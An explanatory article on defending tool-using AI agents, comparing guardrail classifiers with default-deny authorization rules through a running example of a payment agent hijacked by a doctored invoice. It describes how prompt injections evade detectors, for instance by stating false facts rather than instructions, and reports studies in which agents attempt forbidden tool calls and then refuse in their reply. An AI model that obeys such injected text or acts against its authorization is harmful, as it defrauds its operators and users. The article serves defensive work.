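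Screening more text helps only if the classifier has a category for what is wrong. Bedrock's denied topics are the most promising way to supply one. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, a language model judges whether a text matches a topic that the customer has defined in up to 1,000 characters, with up to five sample prompts. The company could define "deleting a storage volume" as a denied topic, and the serialized call to `change` would probably match it. But a call to delete the leftover test volume would probably match too, since `vol-0412` and `vol-0421` differ only in the order of two digits.

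The result check may have a more serious fault. The sample labels every tool result as OUTPUT, which makes ApplyGuardrail use the guardrail's output policies. But in the API settings that AWS documents for the prompt-attack filter, a developer can set a strength and an action for inputs only, so the sample probably checks the invoice for personal data and hateful language but not for injected instructions, which are the main reason to check it. AWS's documentation isn't entirely consistent, because its instructions for the web console mention separate levels for prompts and responses. A team that uses the sample can test this by putting an instruction in an invoice and seeing whether the hook stops it. If it doesn't, labeling tool results as INPUT should fix the problem. Microsoft states more clearly that its Prompt Shields scan for hidden instructions in tool responses as well as in user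 input.

The inbound check covers only the text of the latest user message, which is less than Traub describes. The result check covers only text blocks, so an invoice that arrives as an image passes unchecked. The code also checks only whether the guardrail intervened, so it discards the whole result when it could have passed on a version with the personal data masked.

### How much delay the checks add

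Microsoft estimates that each check in Foundry takes 50 to 100 milliseconds. At that speed, 40 tool calls with two checks each, one on the arguments and one on the result, would add 4 to 8 seconds (40 × 2 × 0.05 to 0.10 s) if the checks run one after another. Traub gives no timings for AWS, which may differ. At the same speed, 40 payments in Traub's sample would take 6 to 12 seconds, because `pay` has two string arguments and each payment needs three checks. Serializing the call lets one check cover both arguments, which is more informative and brings the total back to 4 to 8 seconds.

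That delay is tolerable for most agents. If each of the 40 tool calls follows a three-second model call, the turn takes at least two minutes without the checks, which add 3% to 7%. The harness can hide some of the delay by sending a tool result to the guardrail and the model at the same time, then discarding the model's output if the guardrail intervenes. This is safe as long as only the harness executes the tools, because the model can't act on its own. Starting a payment while the argument check is still running would not be safe.

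Traub recommends saving time by combining classifiers with fast, fixed checks, such as schemas and lists of allowed values. A schema check runs locally and takes almost no time.

### One layer among several

AWS does not claim these checks are enough. Traub assumes the agent already has least-privilege access to its tools, meaning only the permissions its task requires. The guidance on agents in AWS's Well-Architected Framework, its recommended practices for customers, takes the same approach.

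AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* describes five levels of maturity. At the lowest, a company checks only what users type, if anything, and trusts everything else. At the middle level, it has identified every route by which text reaches the agent, including tool results, messages from other agents, retrieved documents and stored memory. It has assigned a check to each route and blocks detected prompt attacks on all of them. At the highest level, it retunes the checks on a schedule and uses false positives and false negatives as its main measures. A company that installed Traub's sample unchanged would probably fall short of the middle level, because the sample labels tool results as OUTPUT.

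AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* warns that if a company filters only its replies to users, credentials and personal data can still leak through messages between agents, memory writes and audit logs.

AWS advises blocking even low-confidence matches for prompt attacks because the potential damage is severe, but this advice is hard to follow without good data. AWS also warns that false positives erode trust and push teams to weaken or disable their guardrails. Even a false-block rate of 0.5% can frequently interrupt long turns, and a team that blocks on weak evidence will likely have a higher rate.

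AWS offers sample software, the Guardrails Optimizer, that repeatedly rewrites topic definitions and changes thresholds until the guardrail reaches a target accuracy on examples the customer has labeled. AWS suggests repeating this monthly or quarterly with samples of real traffic. That requires records, but Bedrock does not automatically send the results of direct ApplyGuardrail calls to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. The developer has to write the logging code, which Traub's sample does not include.

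In separate guidance on agent security, AWS calls prompt-attack filters an essential requirement and says guardrails can be highly effective against injection, but advises customers not to rely on prompts and guardrails alone. For data entering an agent's memory, AWS uses a fixed schema to reject malformed input before the classifier runs.

AWS recommends further layers for tool calls. *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends comparing every argument with a schema before the tool runs, including the numbers that Traub's sample skips. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends that a gateway outside the agent authorize every call based on which agent is acting and for which user, and that a person review high-risk changes before they happen. In the running example, the reviewer might notice that `vol-0421` is the production database.

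## The case for fixed authorization rules

In the running example, a program can catch the fraudster's account number, 8820-5516, with one lookup in the company's supplier list, even though nothing about the number itself shows whose it is. The case for authorization rules is that most dangerous actions can be caught this way. Whether an agent may act usually depends on who is asking, which resource the action affects and how much money or data it moves. Companies already keep these facts in supplier records, staff directories and database permissions, so a rule can check them exactly.

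An exact check is also harder for an attacker to evade. He can reword a hidden instruction until a classifier's score falls below the threshold, but rewording it won't add his account to the supplier list. The rule blocks a payment to an unlisted account whether the cause was an injection, a doctored invoice or the model's own mistake.

### The AWS and SANS guidance

In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse, who runs agent security at AWS, and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the security training organization SANS, argued for fixed authorization rules in advice to companies that run or are building agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they recommend "default-deny" for tool calls, meaning a policy engine blocks every call that no rule allows. They consider this the most critical design pattern for securing agents and write that "the model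 is never the control". They want a person to approve high-impact actions regardless of the confidence score, but would let low-impact actions with high confidence run unattended.

According to Rittenhouse's AWS post *Agentic security*, the original is a chapter in SANS's 2026 Cloud Security Exchange eBook. SANS also lists experts from Google Cloud and Microsoft among the contributors.

Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The payment agent has all three, because it can read customer records, reads invoices from strangers, and can send text out in a payment memo. Taking away its access to the customer table would remove much of the danger without affecting its job. They also recommend backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. Such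 a backup would let the company recover the production database if the agent deleted `vol-0421`.

This guidance is expert advice rather than an experimental result. AWS has a commercial interest in it because AWS developed Cedar, one of the two policy tools the guidance names along with Open Policy Agent.

### How a policy engine decides

AWS's own policy engine for agents, AgentCore Policy, became generally available in March 2026 and runs in thirteen regions, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A company writes its rules in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization, and attaches them to its agent gateway. Each tool call that reaches the gateway becomes a request with four parts, which AWS's *Schema constraints* defines:

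| Part | What it holds | In the Northgate payment |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The caller's identity, with details from the login token | The clerk, in accounts payable |
| Action | The tool | `pay` |
| Resource | The gateway | The company's gateway |
| Context | The tool's arguments | The account, amount and memo |

A rule either permits or forbids the requests that meet its conditions. The engine combines all the rules as follows:

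allow(*r*) = (at least one permit rule matches *r*) and (no forbid rule matches *r*)

If no rule matches, the engine denies the call. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar has no loops or stateful operations, so decisions are quick and the same request always gets the same answer. Without stateful operations, though, a rule that can cap a single payment can't keep a running total.

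The engine can apply its rules before the agent calls any tool. When the agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always deny, so those tools never appear in the model's context.

AWS can also check the rules themselves by translating them into mathematical formulas. This analysis finds conflicts, rules that allow everything, and rules that can never allow anything, such as one requiring a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. It also shows whether a change loosens the rules. In AWS's example, an administrator adds a condition to an exception that blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. The exception then covers fewer orders, so the gateway allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that it would have refused before, even though the longer rule looks stricter.

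The analysis can't show whether a consistent rule is the one the company wanted. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, refunds may be "$500 or less", but the rule meant to enforce this is `amount < 500`, which would refuse every refund of exactly $500.

A rule is also only as reliable as the facts it uses. The clerk's department comes from the login token, which the model can't change, but the model writes the tool call's arguments. That's fine for a payment limit, because the amount in the call is the amount the bank will pay. It is less safe for a fact about something outside the call, such as when an order was placed. Another of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the tool call. An agent would get past the rule by writing a more recent date, unless the refund tool checks the date against the order.

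### A rule for each tool

For `pay`, the company could write the following rule, with the gateway's real identifier in place of `GATEWAY-ID`:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___pay",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY-ID"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("department") &&
  principal.getTag("department") == "accounts-payable" &&
  ["4471-0093", "2750-1188"].contains(context.input.account) &&
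  context.input.amount <= 50000
};
```

In plain English, the rule allows accounts payable staff to have the agent pay up to 50,000 to either of two listed accounts. The payment to 4471-0093 goes through, and the one to 8820-5516 fails because no rule permits it. The fraudster's remaining option is to get his account onto the list, for example by persuading an employee that Northgate has changed banks. So the company has to protect the list at least as carefully as it protects the agent.

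The `query` tool is harder, because its only argument is a string of SQL. A Cedar rule could decide who may use the tool, but it has no good way to decide which data a query will return. It could search the string for the word "customers", but that would miss a query that reaches the same records through another table, and would block harmless queries that happen to contain the word. The database is a better place for this rule. If the agent's query runs with the clerk's permissions, one line of SQL can do most of the work:

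```
GRANT SELECT ON invoices TO accounts_payable;
```

If staff in accounts payable have no other permissions, the database returns invoice 2207 and refuses `SELECT * FROM customers`.

This works only if the clerk's identity reaches the database. Otherwise the agent logs in with its own account, which needs enough access to serve all its users. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* describes a design AWS published in August 2026 for passing along the user's permissions. In AWS's example, sales and finance staff share one agent. When an employee logs in, the identity provider adds their department to the login token. AgentCore checks the token and can reject the request before it reaches the agent. The agent's requests to other services include the authorization details, and each service controls what it returns. DynamoDB, an AWS database, returns only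 the department's records, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules for that employee.

AWS describes a way to obtain temporary credentials with narrower permissions than the agent normally has. The developer can give each tool connection its own set, so a tool that reads invoices doesn't also have permission to delete volumes.

The protection is weaker for document search in Bedrock Knowledge Bases, where a metadata filter separates the departments' documents. AWS notes that this filter works at the application layer and recommends separate knowledge bases for companies that need stricter isolation.

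AWS claims that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass" the boundaries set by a user's permissions. This is reasonable if the services enforce them correctly, but those permissions limit the agent to what the user may access, not to what the task requires. If a sales manager has access to every customer record, the manager's agent could still read all of them when it needed only one.

For `change`, the rule should allow deletion of production resources only after approval. The gateway receives the string `vol-0421` but has no record that this is the production database. The company could list its production volumes and forbid their deletion, but then a new production volume would have no protection until somebody added it. With default-deny, it's safer to list the volumes that the agent may delete:

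```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Cloud___change",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY-ID"
)
when {
  context.input.action == "delete" &&
  (["vol-0412"].contains(context.input.resource) ||
   (principal.hasTag("role") &&
    principal.getTag("role") == "deletion-approver"))
};
```

The agent can now delete the leftover test volume but not `vol-0421`. To delete anything else, it has to submit a request to a separate approval system. If a person approves, that system makes the call with a token that carries the approver's role. An `approved` argument in the tool call would provide no protection, because the model could set it to "true" itself.

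AWS warns that relying on people as the main control leads to approval fatigue, in which reviewers stop paying attention. The rule limits this problem by sending only unlisted deletions to a reviewer.

### How many requirements rules can express

Three well-chosen rules don't show that rules cover most of what a company needs. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules do cover most of it, using three benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for comparing agents. The agents were an airline's customer-service agent (τ²-Bench), a voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench) and an assistant for medical records (MedAgentBench). The researchers read each agent's written policy and judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement.

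Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. That included 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. For 88 of the 93, simple methods were enough, such as checking a tool's arguments, asking the user to confirm or showing a fixed message. The other five needed more complicated methods that track the order of actions or the flow of information.

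The requirements that code couldn't enforce fell into four groups: tone and style, not making things up, following a procedure, and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", and somebody has to interpret what counts as asking. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but that would turn away customers who ask in other words.

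Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the rules. In both cases the model had the full policy in its prompt.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, without rules | Tasks completed, without rules | Tasks completed, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

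With the rules, violations necessarily fell to zero in every case, because the researchers counted only violations that their rules could detect, and the rules blocked all of those. The models' compliance with rules stated in the prompt is more informative. On 50 extra medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of them. Both models are old and a current one would probably do better, but even a low rate of violations matters when a payment is irreversible.

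Agents also completed more tasks with the rules in all four comparisons, though only the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. This matters because a common objection to rules is that they get in the way. The researchers suggest that the error message from a blocked call helps the agent find an acceptable alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

The 74% figure is less reliable because language models wrote the medical policy, which the original benchmark lacked. Without that policy, the share rises to 59 of 69, or 86%. But all three agents have narrow jobs and a fixed set of tools. The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and found only five with checkable rules for the agent's behavior in general, all for agents of this kind. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. Writing them for an agent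 that can browse any website and run any command is much harder.

The figure also doesn't apply directly to a gateway. Many of the study's rules check the application's own data, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer or whether the flight has already left. A rule in AgentCore Policy gets the caller's identity and the tool call's arguments, so it could probably express fewer of these requirements unless the tools did some of the checking.

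To check who owned a ticket, the researchers in the study added the user's ID as an argument that the model fills in. A manipulated agent could supply the real owner's ID, so in a real deployment, a company should take the user's ID from the login token instead.

### Typed action contracts

A company can also put the rules inside the application that carries out the action. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) does this with typed action contracts. Each contract describes one action the agent may take and specifies the arguments and their types, the permission the user needs, a validation function and the application's code for carrying out the action. The agent receives only the contracts the current user has permission to use. When it picks one, the software checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and validates the data before carrying out the action.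 Some actions also require the user's confirmation.

In the running example, a contract could replace `pay(account, amount, memo)` with `pay_invoice(invoice_id)`. The application would look up Northgate's account in its supplier records and the amount in the approved purchase order. The account number on the doctored invoice would never be passed as an argument, and the company wouldn't have to copy its supplier list into a gateway rule.

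Sohail and Haider tested their system in a deployed business application for managing clients. They ran 25 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, first with all the protections on and then with the permission filter, validation and confirmation off. The agent completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe in the first run. With those three protections off, it completed 17 and made two harmful changes.

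In one of the two harmful changes, the agent added a note to the wrong client, and in the other it changed the wrong client's data. The application's own security checks allowed both because the user had permission to make the changes and the data was valid. Deleting `vol-0421` instead of `vol-0412` is the same kind of mistake. With the protections on, when a user asked to update "John" and there were three Johns, the system listed them and the user chose one. But it asked for clarification in only three of four ambiguous cases, so this protection isn't as exact as a permission check.

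The protections also seem to have helped the agent finish its work. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and phone number, the validation error listed the missing fields, and the agent asked the user for them. Without validation, the agent got a general error, guessed, and needed three rounds.

This is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. Sohail and Haider tested their own system, ran each scenario once and designed many of the scenarios to provoke the failures the system prevents. If two harmful changes fell at random between the two conditions, both would occur in the same condition about half the time. With the protections on, a person also had to step in for 8 of the 25 tasks, compared with none when they were off.

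### Unforeseen cases, permitted harm and upkeep

The most common objection to fixed rules is that the people who write them can't foresee every attack. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the best evidence for this objection and divides threats into two types. A lexical threat contains a recognizable sign of danger, such as the command `rm -rf /`, which deletes all the files on a computer. A semantic threat looks like ordinary work. For example, an agent may use the same command to send data to a monitoring service or to an attacker's server, and it may read a stored password for debugging or for theft.

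Yang wrote an extra set of rules for cloud systems and tested it on actions that he hadn't used to write it. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it didn't change in three categories of semantic threat, staying at 29% for data and databases, 59% for monitoring and 50% for the software supply chain. Four language models from two providers, acting as judges, scored between 83.6% and 85.2% overall on the same actions.

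Rules did much better on a separate set of 630 actions, reaching 95.4% accuracy on their own and missing 6.1% of the threats. Adding a judge that overruled them only when it was confident cut the misses to 0.9%, with no increase in false alarms. On Yang's evidence, rules are enough for most lexical threats, but a model is needed for semantic ones.

However, Yang tested rules that search for known bad patterns, whereas default-deny rules permit only what a company has approved. They don't have to recognize an attacker's server, because they block every server that isn't on a list. If the agent has no permission to export a table, they block the export however innocent the command looks. The company therefore has to foresee its agent's legitimate work, but not every possible attack. This is realistic for an agent that pays invoices and much less so for a general assistant. Default-deny rules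 also don't remove semantic threats completely. An attacker may be able to misuse a server on the list, and an engineer who is allowed to read a password for debugging may also read it to steal it.

A more serious objection is that a permitted action can still be harmful. The agent might pay a listed supplier for goods that never arrived, or edit the wrong client's record, as in Sohail and Haider's test. Defenders of rules can reply that the damage is limited, since the `pay` rule allows payments of at most 50,000, and only to known suppliers, from whom the company may get the money back. They can also add a human check for the most damaging permitted actions. But these measures only reduce the harm, because a rule based on identity, resource and amount can't distinguish two actions that are the same in all three.

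Rules also need maintenance because suppliers change banks, employees change departments, and teams create new volumes. One of Sohail and Haider's contracts had incomplete default values and caused five validation failures in a row before somebody fixed it. Hong and colleagues left out ten medical rules because they had no expert to supply facts such as the right dosage units for each drug.

Classifiers need regular retuning too, so maintenance is not a clear point in their favor. Some rule errors are also easier to notice. With default-deny, a missing permission blocks a legitimate payment, and the clerk complains the same day. A classifier's miss prompts no such complaint. But neither does a rule that permits too much, and people under deadline pressure tend to fix a blocked payment by loosening the rule.

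To make rules easier to write, AWS lets administrators describe them in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar. The gateway then checks the translation for logical errors, but a person still has to confirm that it matches what the administrator meant. In Yang's system, the judge uses its own decisions to write new rules for lexical threats. In a simulation, these rules cut the share of actions that needed the judge from 50% to 44%.

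### Classifier scores as inputs to a rule

Companies can combine the two approaches. Since 17 June 2026, rules in AgentCore Policy have been able to use results from Bedrock Guardrails. According to Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, whoever writes the rule adds a "when guardrails" clause with a threshold. When a call arrives, the gateway sends the text to Guardrails, gets back a score from 0 to 1 and passes the score to the policy engine, which compares it with the threshold. The agent's code doesn't change.

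For `pay`, the company could require a listed account, an amount of at most 50,000 and a low score for sensitive data. The first two conditions stop the payment to the fraudster's account. The third can stop a payment that goes to a listed supplier but has the database password in its memo, which the other conditions would allow. Rules can also use guardrail results on tool output, so the company could screen an invoice's text for injected instructions.

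In this design the rule is fixed but the score isn't certain. Given the same score, the engine always makes the same decision, and AWS logs every evaluation so that an auditor can see what happened. But a threshold written in Cedar doesn't make the classifier any more accurate. If rules deny a share *d* of harmful calls and the classifier has recall *R* on the rest, the share that gets through is:

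(1 − *d*)(1 − *R*)

If, hypothetically, the rules block 80% of harmful calls (*d*) and the classifier catches 75% of the rest (*R*), 5% of harmful calls get through. The rules alone would let through 20%, and a classifier alone with 75% recall on all harmful calls would let through 25%. The real benefit of combining them is probably smaller, because the harmful calls that satisfy the rules look most like ordinary work, so the classifier's recall on them is likely to be lower than on harmful calls in general. The classifier would also still block some of the company's legitimate payments that the rules allow.

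A company should use the classifier's score only to block payments that the fixed rules would allow. If a low score were enough to permit a payment, an attacker who fooled the classifier would get the money. If the payment must also satisfy the payee list and the limit, an attacker who fools the classifier can get only what those rules allow.

The engine can only allow or deny a call, so a company that wants a person to review borderline scores has to build that step separately. The combined feature launched in five regions, compared with thirteen for the rules alone. Both apply only to calls that go through the gateway.

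## Whether a harmful action can be recognized from its text

A guardrail classifier can only help with harmful calls that look different from legitimate ones. The case for screening every tool call depends on many harmful calls looking different, while the case for fixed rules depends on many looking ordinary. Both sides have good examples, such as the password in a payment memo for screening and the deletion of `vol-0421` for rules, but settling the dispute requires measuring how common each kind of call is.

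### How an agent test works

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent through the material it reads. It simulates banking, Slack, travel and an office workspace. Each setting has ordinary user tasks and injection goals, which are things an attacker wants the agent to do. The tester pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, so banking's 16 tasks and 9 goals produce 144 runs. The four settings together produce 949. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* lists results for 29 agents.

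In each AgentDojo run, the agent works on the user's task, and a tool's output contains the attacker's instruction. AgentDojo then checks separately whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

A researcher who adds a guardrail to such a test can count three different things:

| Unit | What the researcher counts | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Whether the classifier flags a piece of text, such as the attacker's instruction | Whether the agent would have obeyed it |
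| Call | Whether the classifier flags a proposed tool call | What the agent does after a block |
| Whole task | Whether the attack succeeded and whether the user's task got done | Which calls the guardrail wrongly blocked |

The choice of unit can change the result completely. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Ray (2026) ran a small agent through all 949 AgentDojo combinations three times. In two of these rounds, a second language model scored each proposed call for risk, and the software dropped calls that scored at or above a threshold.

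| Judge | Successful attacks | User tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 949 | 25.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, threshold 0.7 | 30 of 949 | 24.3% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, threshold 0.5 | 4 of 949 | 18.0% | 78% |

The 3B judge prevented 91% of attacks, but it did so by blocking almost four in five calls. A guardrail that blocked every call would have prevented all the attacks, so the prevention rate alone doesn't show that a judge works well. In the workspace setting, no attack succeeded even without a judge, yet the 3B judge blocked 85% of calls and cut completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge blocked far fewer calls, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the settings. The agent and the judges were all small models, so the rates themselves are weak evidence of how products perform in late 2026.

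Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next, an effect that scoring a fixed list of calls can't capture. When Ray repeated the three settings where attacks had succeeded, 34 attacks worked only without the 3B judge and 5 worked only with it. In those five runs, the block led the agent to take different actions, and an attack then succeeded.

AgentDojo labels whole runs, so it is hard to use for measuring recall on individual calls. Ray logged every call but chose not to copy the run's label onto each one, because a successful attack usually includes harmless calls too. In the Northgate example, the agent makes a legitimate query to fetch the doctored invoice before it makes the illegitimate payment.

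Guardrails can also detect an attack without stopping it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing guardrails on another set of agent tasks, Agent Security Bench. On average, the guardrails detected 58.57% of prompt injections. They stopped fewer than 37.26% of the attacks they detected, and the agent still completed the user's original task in less than 2.31% of cases. Multiplying the first two figures suggests that the guardrails detected and stopped at most about 22% of attacks.

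Many of these tasks mixed a legitimate request with an injected one, so refusing the whole task also left the legitimate request undone. Sun and colleagues built a guardrail that reads the user's request, the history and the proposed action, and can have the agent revise its plan. With a Qwen3-32B agent and instructions hidden in tool results, attacks succeeded in 6% of runs and the agent completed 62% of the tasks. With ToolSafe, an earlier guardrail, attacks succeeded in a similar 10% of runs, but the agent completed only 16% of the tasks. The researchers were testing their own system, but the comparison shows why attack success alone is a poor measure of a guardrail.

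### What Llama Guard recognized

Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a later, eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's classifier. The first test set contained 60 tool calls that Ray had labeled, including destructive actions and violations of policies on payments and personal data. Llama Guard flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the legitimate calls. On AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of the injections, with a false-block rate of 10%.

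Those AgentDojo figures are for messages. Ray gave the classifier only the text of the 97 user tasks and 35 injection goals, without tool calls, tool results or history. The 54% is 19 of the 35 goals, and with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 70%.

Ray concludes that "a guardrail's reach is its discrimination on *your* violation class", meaning that a classifier protects a company only as far as it can distinguish that company's violations from its ordinary work, whatever its builders designed it to detect. Northgate's customer worries about payments to strangers, bulk exports of customer data and deleted production volumes. A classifier trained on violence and illegal weapons has learned little about these. Llama Guard's predecessor had the same problem with text, scoring lower on conversations labeled under a different definition of harm.

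I would put less weight on the drop from 85% to 54% as a measurement of this effect.

One of the two test sets also contains complete tool calls, while the other contains only instructions. The missing tool names and arguments may explain some of the difference in results.

General-purpose models had trouble with AgentDojo as well. Ray had 23 models, including some built as guardrails, score the same 132 instructions. Ray compared them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate item. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The 23 models got between 0.660 and 0.858, and larger models weren't reliably better. Gemma 2 9B, one of the better-known small models, got 0.813. At a threshold strict enough to miss only about 1% of the violations, it blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

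On the 60 labeled tool calls, by contrast, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.98. It could catch about 94% of violations while wrongly blocking 3% of legitimate calls. So a small model can recognize some harmful calls very well, at least when a researcher has chosen clear examples.

The labels may explain part of the gap. AgentDojo labels an injection goal as a violation because an attacker asked for it, and some of these goals look like ordinary errands. Ray found that models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with AgentDojo's labels. The models may have judged the text sensibly and still been wrong by those labels, which depend on who made the request. Ray adds that the models could also share a blind spot.

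### The same call with different authority

To test the effect of an instruction's source, Ray built 123 pairs of cases from AgentDojo. Both cases in a pair contained the same tool call and the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in the first and from a tool's output in the second. Only the second call was unauthorized.

A check that reads only the call must give the authorized and unauthorized cases the same score, so it can do no better than chance. Given the context as well, Qwen2.5 7B scored the unauthorized call higher in 116 pairs, tied in 6 and got one wrong. The 3B version tied in 108 pairs and got the other 15 right, while a 0.5B version tied in all 123. The context therefore contained enough information to tell the two cases apart, but the smaller models mostly failed to use it. Real traffic would probably be harder, since Ray stated clearly where each instruction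 came from.

The theoretical part of Ray's study explains why a better model can't always fix this. It uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics about the best possible test. For any information *I* that a check receives and any miss rate β that a company will tolerate, there is a lowest achievable false-block rate, written roc_I(β). No other model, threshold or combination of models can beat it with the same information. If the check gets additional information, giving it *I′* in total, the best achievable rate can improve or stay the same:

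roc_I′(β) ≤ roc_I(β)

A simple calculation shows what this means for tool calls. Suppose a share *u* of harmful calls look exactly like ordinary legitimate calls, and the check blocks a share *f* of legitimate calls. At best, it catches all the recognizable harmful calls, but it catches the others only as often as it blocks legitimate ones. Its recall *R* therefore has a ceiling:

R ≤ (1 − u) + u × f

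If, hypothetically, 40% of harmful calls look ordinary and the company accepts a false-block rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 60.4%. A better classifier can get closer to that limit, but raising the limit requires more information, such as the clerk's request or the supplier list.

Attackers can exploit the same limit by leaving the agent's task alone and changing one value in it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, built at Amazon, for such attacks. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a false refund policy that supports a claim of $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to refund this buyer, so only the amount is wrong. The doctored Northgate invoice works the same way.

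For this reason, Zhang and colleagues count planted content as indirect prompt injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, however it is worded. The buyer may describe the damage but may not set the refund. They wrote 90 cases and varied how the planted text justified the same harmful result. Some versions gave a direct instruction, while others made a false claim, for example about the rules or the current state of the order.

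A defense that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of direct instructions to 2.4%, averaged over five models. With the same defense, false claims about what a displayed value meant succeeded 9.5% of the time, and false claims about the current state succeeded 12.1% of the time. A detector that looks for instructions has less to find in a sentence that only states a wrong total.

A defense that restricts the agent's tool calls by policy reduced the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the attacks generally used the expected tool and changed only a value. A rule that checks the refund against the order record would stop the $1,074.99 payment. But in 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in free text, such as the body of an email, and there is often no record to check that against.

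Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* found a similar divide with openly available models. The detector PIGuard worked well on instructions hidden in emails and tables, but general judge models had difficulty recognizing faulty tool calls.

### Checking the reply or the call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether a safe reply indicates a safe action, using six models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and infrastructure. Its GAP benchmark measures whether the agent's own model refuses a harmful request. It does not test guardrail classifiers, so it provides no recall or false-block rate for them.

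In the main scenarios, a user asks for something forbidden, such as patient records, often with a known jailbreak technique. The researchers used three versions of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions): one was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorized, and one encouraged it to use tools. Fixed program code then checked whether the model had attempted a forbidden call, and a separate check looked for a refusal in its final reply.

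| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | No forbidden call, tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Claude leads mostly because it uses tools less often. With the neutral prompt, it called no tool in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

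With the safety prompt, some models attempted the forbidden action and then refused in their reply. This happened in 219 runs, or about 5%. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 replies, and in 211 of those runs it had also attempted a forbidden call. In all of these cases, a guardrail that reads only the final reply would find a refusal. A guardrail that reads tool calls would receive the forbidden call, although the benchmark can't show whether it would recognize the call as harmful.

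In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) directly compared checks on an agent's reply with checks on its tool calls. They work at Responsible AI Labs, which built the guardrail, so the company was testing its own product. They ran 400 scenarios with each of four models, for 1,600 runs per condition. The check on tool calls also reads the surrounding context, including the user's request and the agent's reasoning.

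| Condition | Unsafe actions carried out | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | n/a |
| Check of the text only | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| Check of the tool call before it runs | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| Check of the tool call, then a repaired plan | 7.1% | 1.7% |

In Verma and colleagues' study, checking calls before they ran reduced unsafe actions by 27%. Almost three-quarters of the unsafe actions still went through, even though the guardrail had the user's request. The 33% reduction that the study attributes to checking comes from the last condition, in which the agent could also revise its plan.

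The difference between checking the text and checking the tool call was not statistically significant (p = 0.744), so the experiment doesn't establish that checking tool calls works better on average. Results also differed greatly between models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text check cut unsafe actions from 8.0% to 2.4%, while the tool-call check cut them only to 6.8%. For the other three models, the tool-call check did better. Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's tendency to make no tool calls when it refuses in text.

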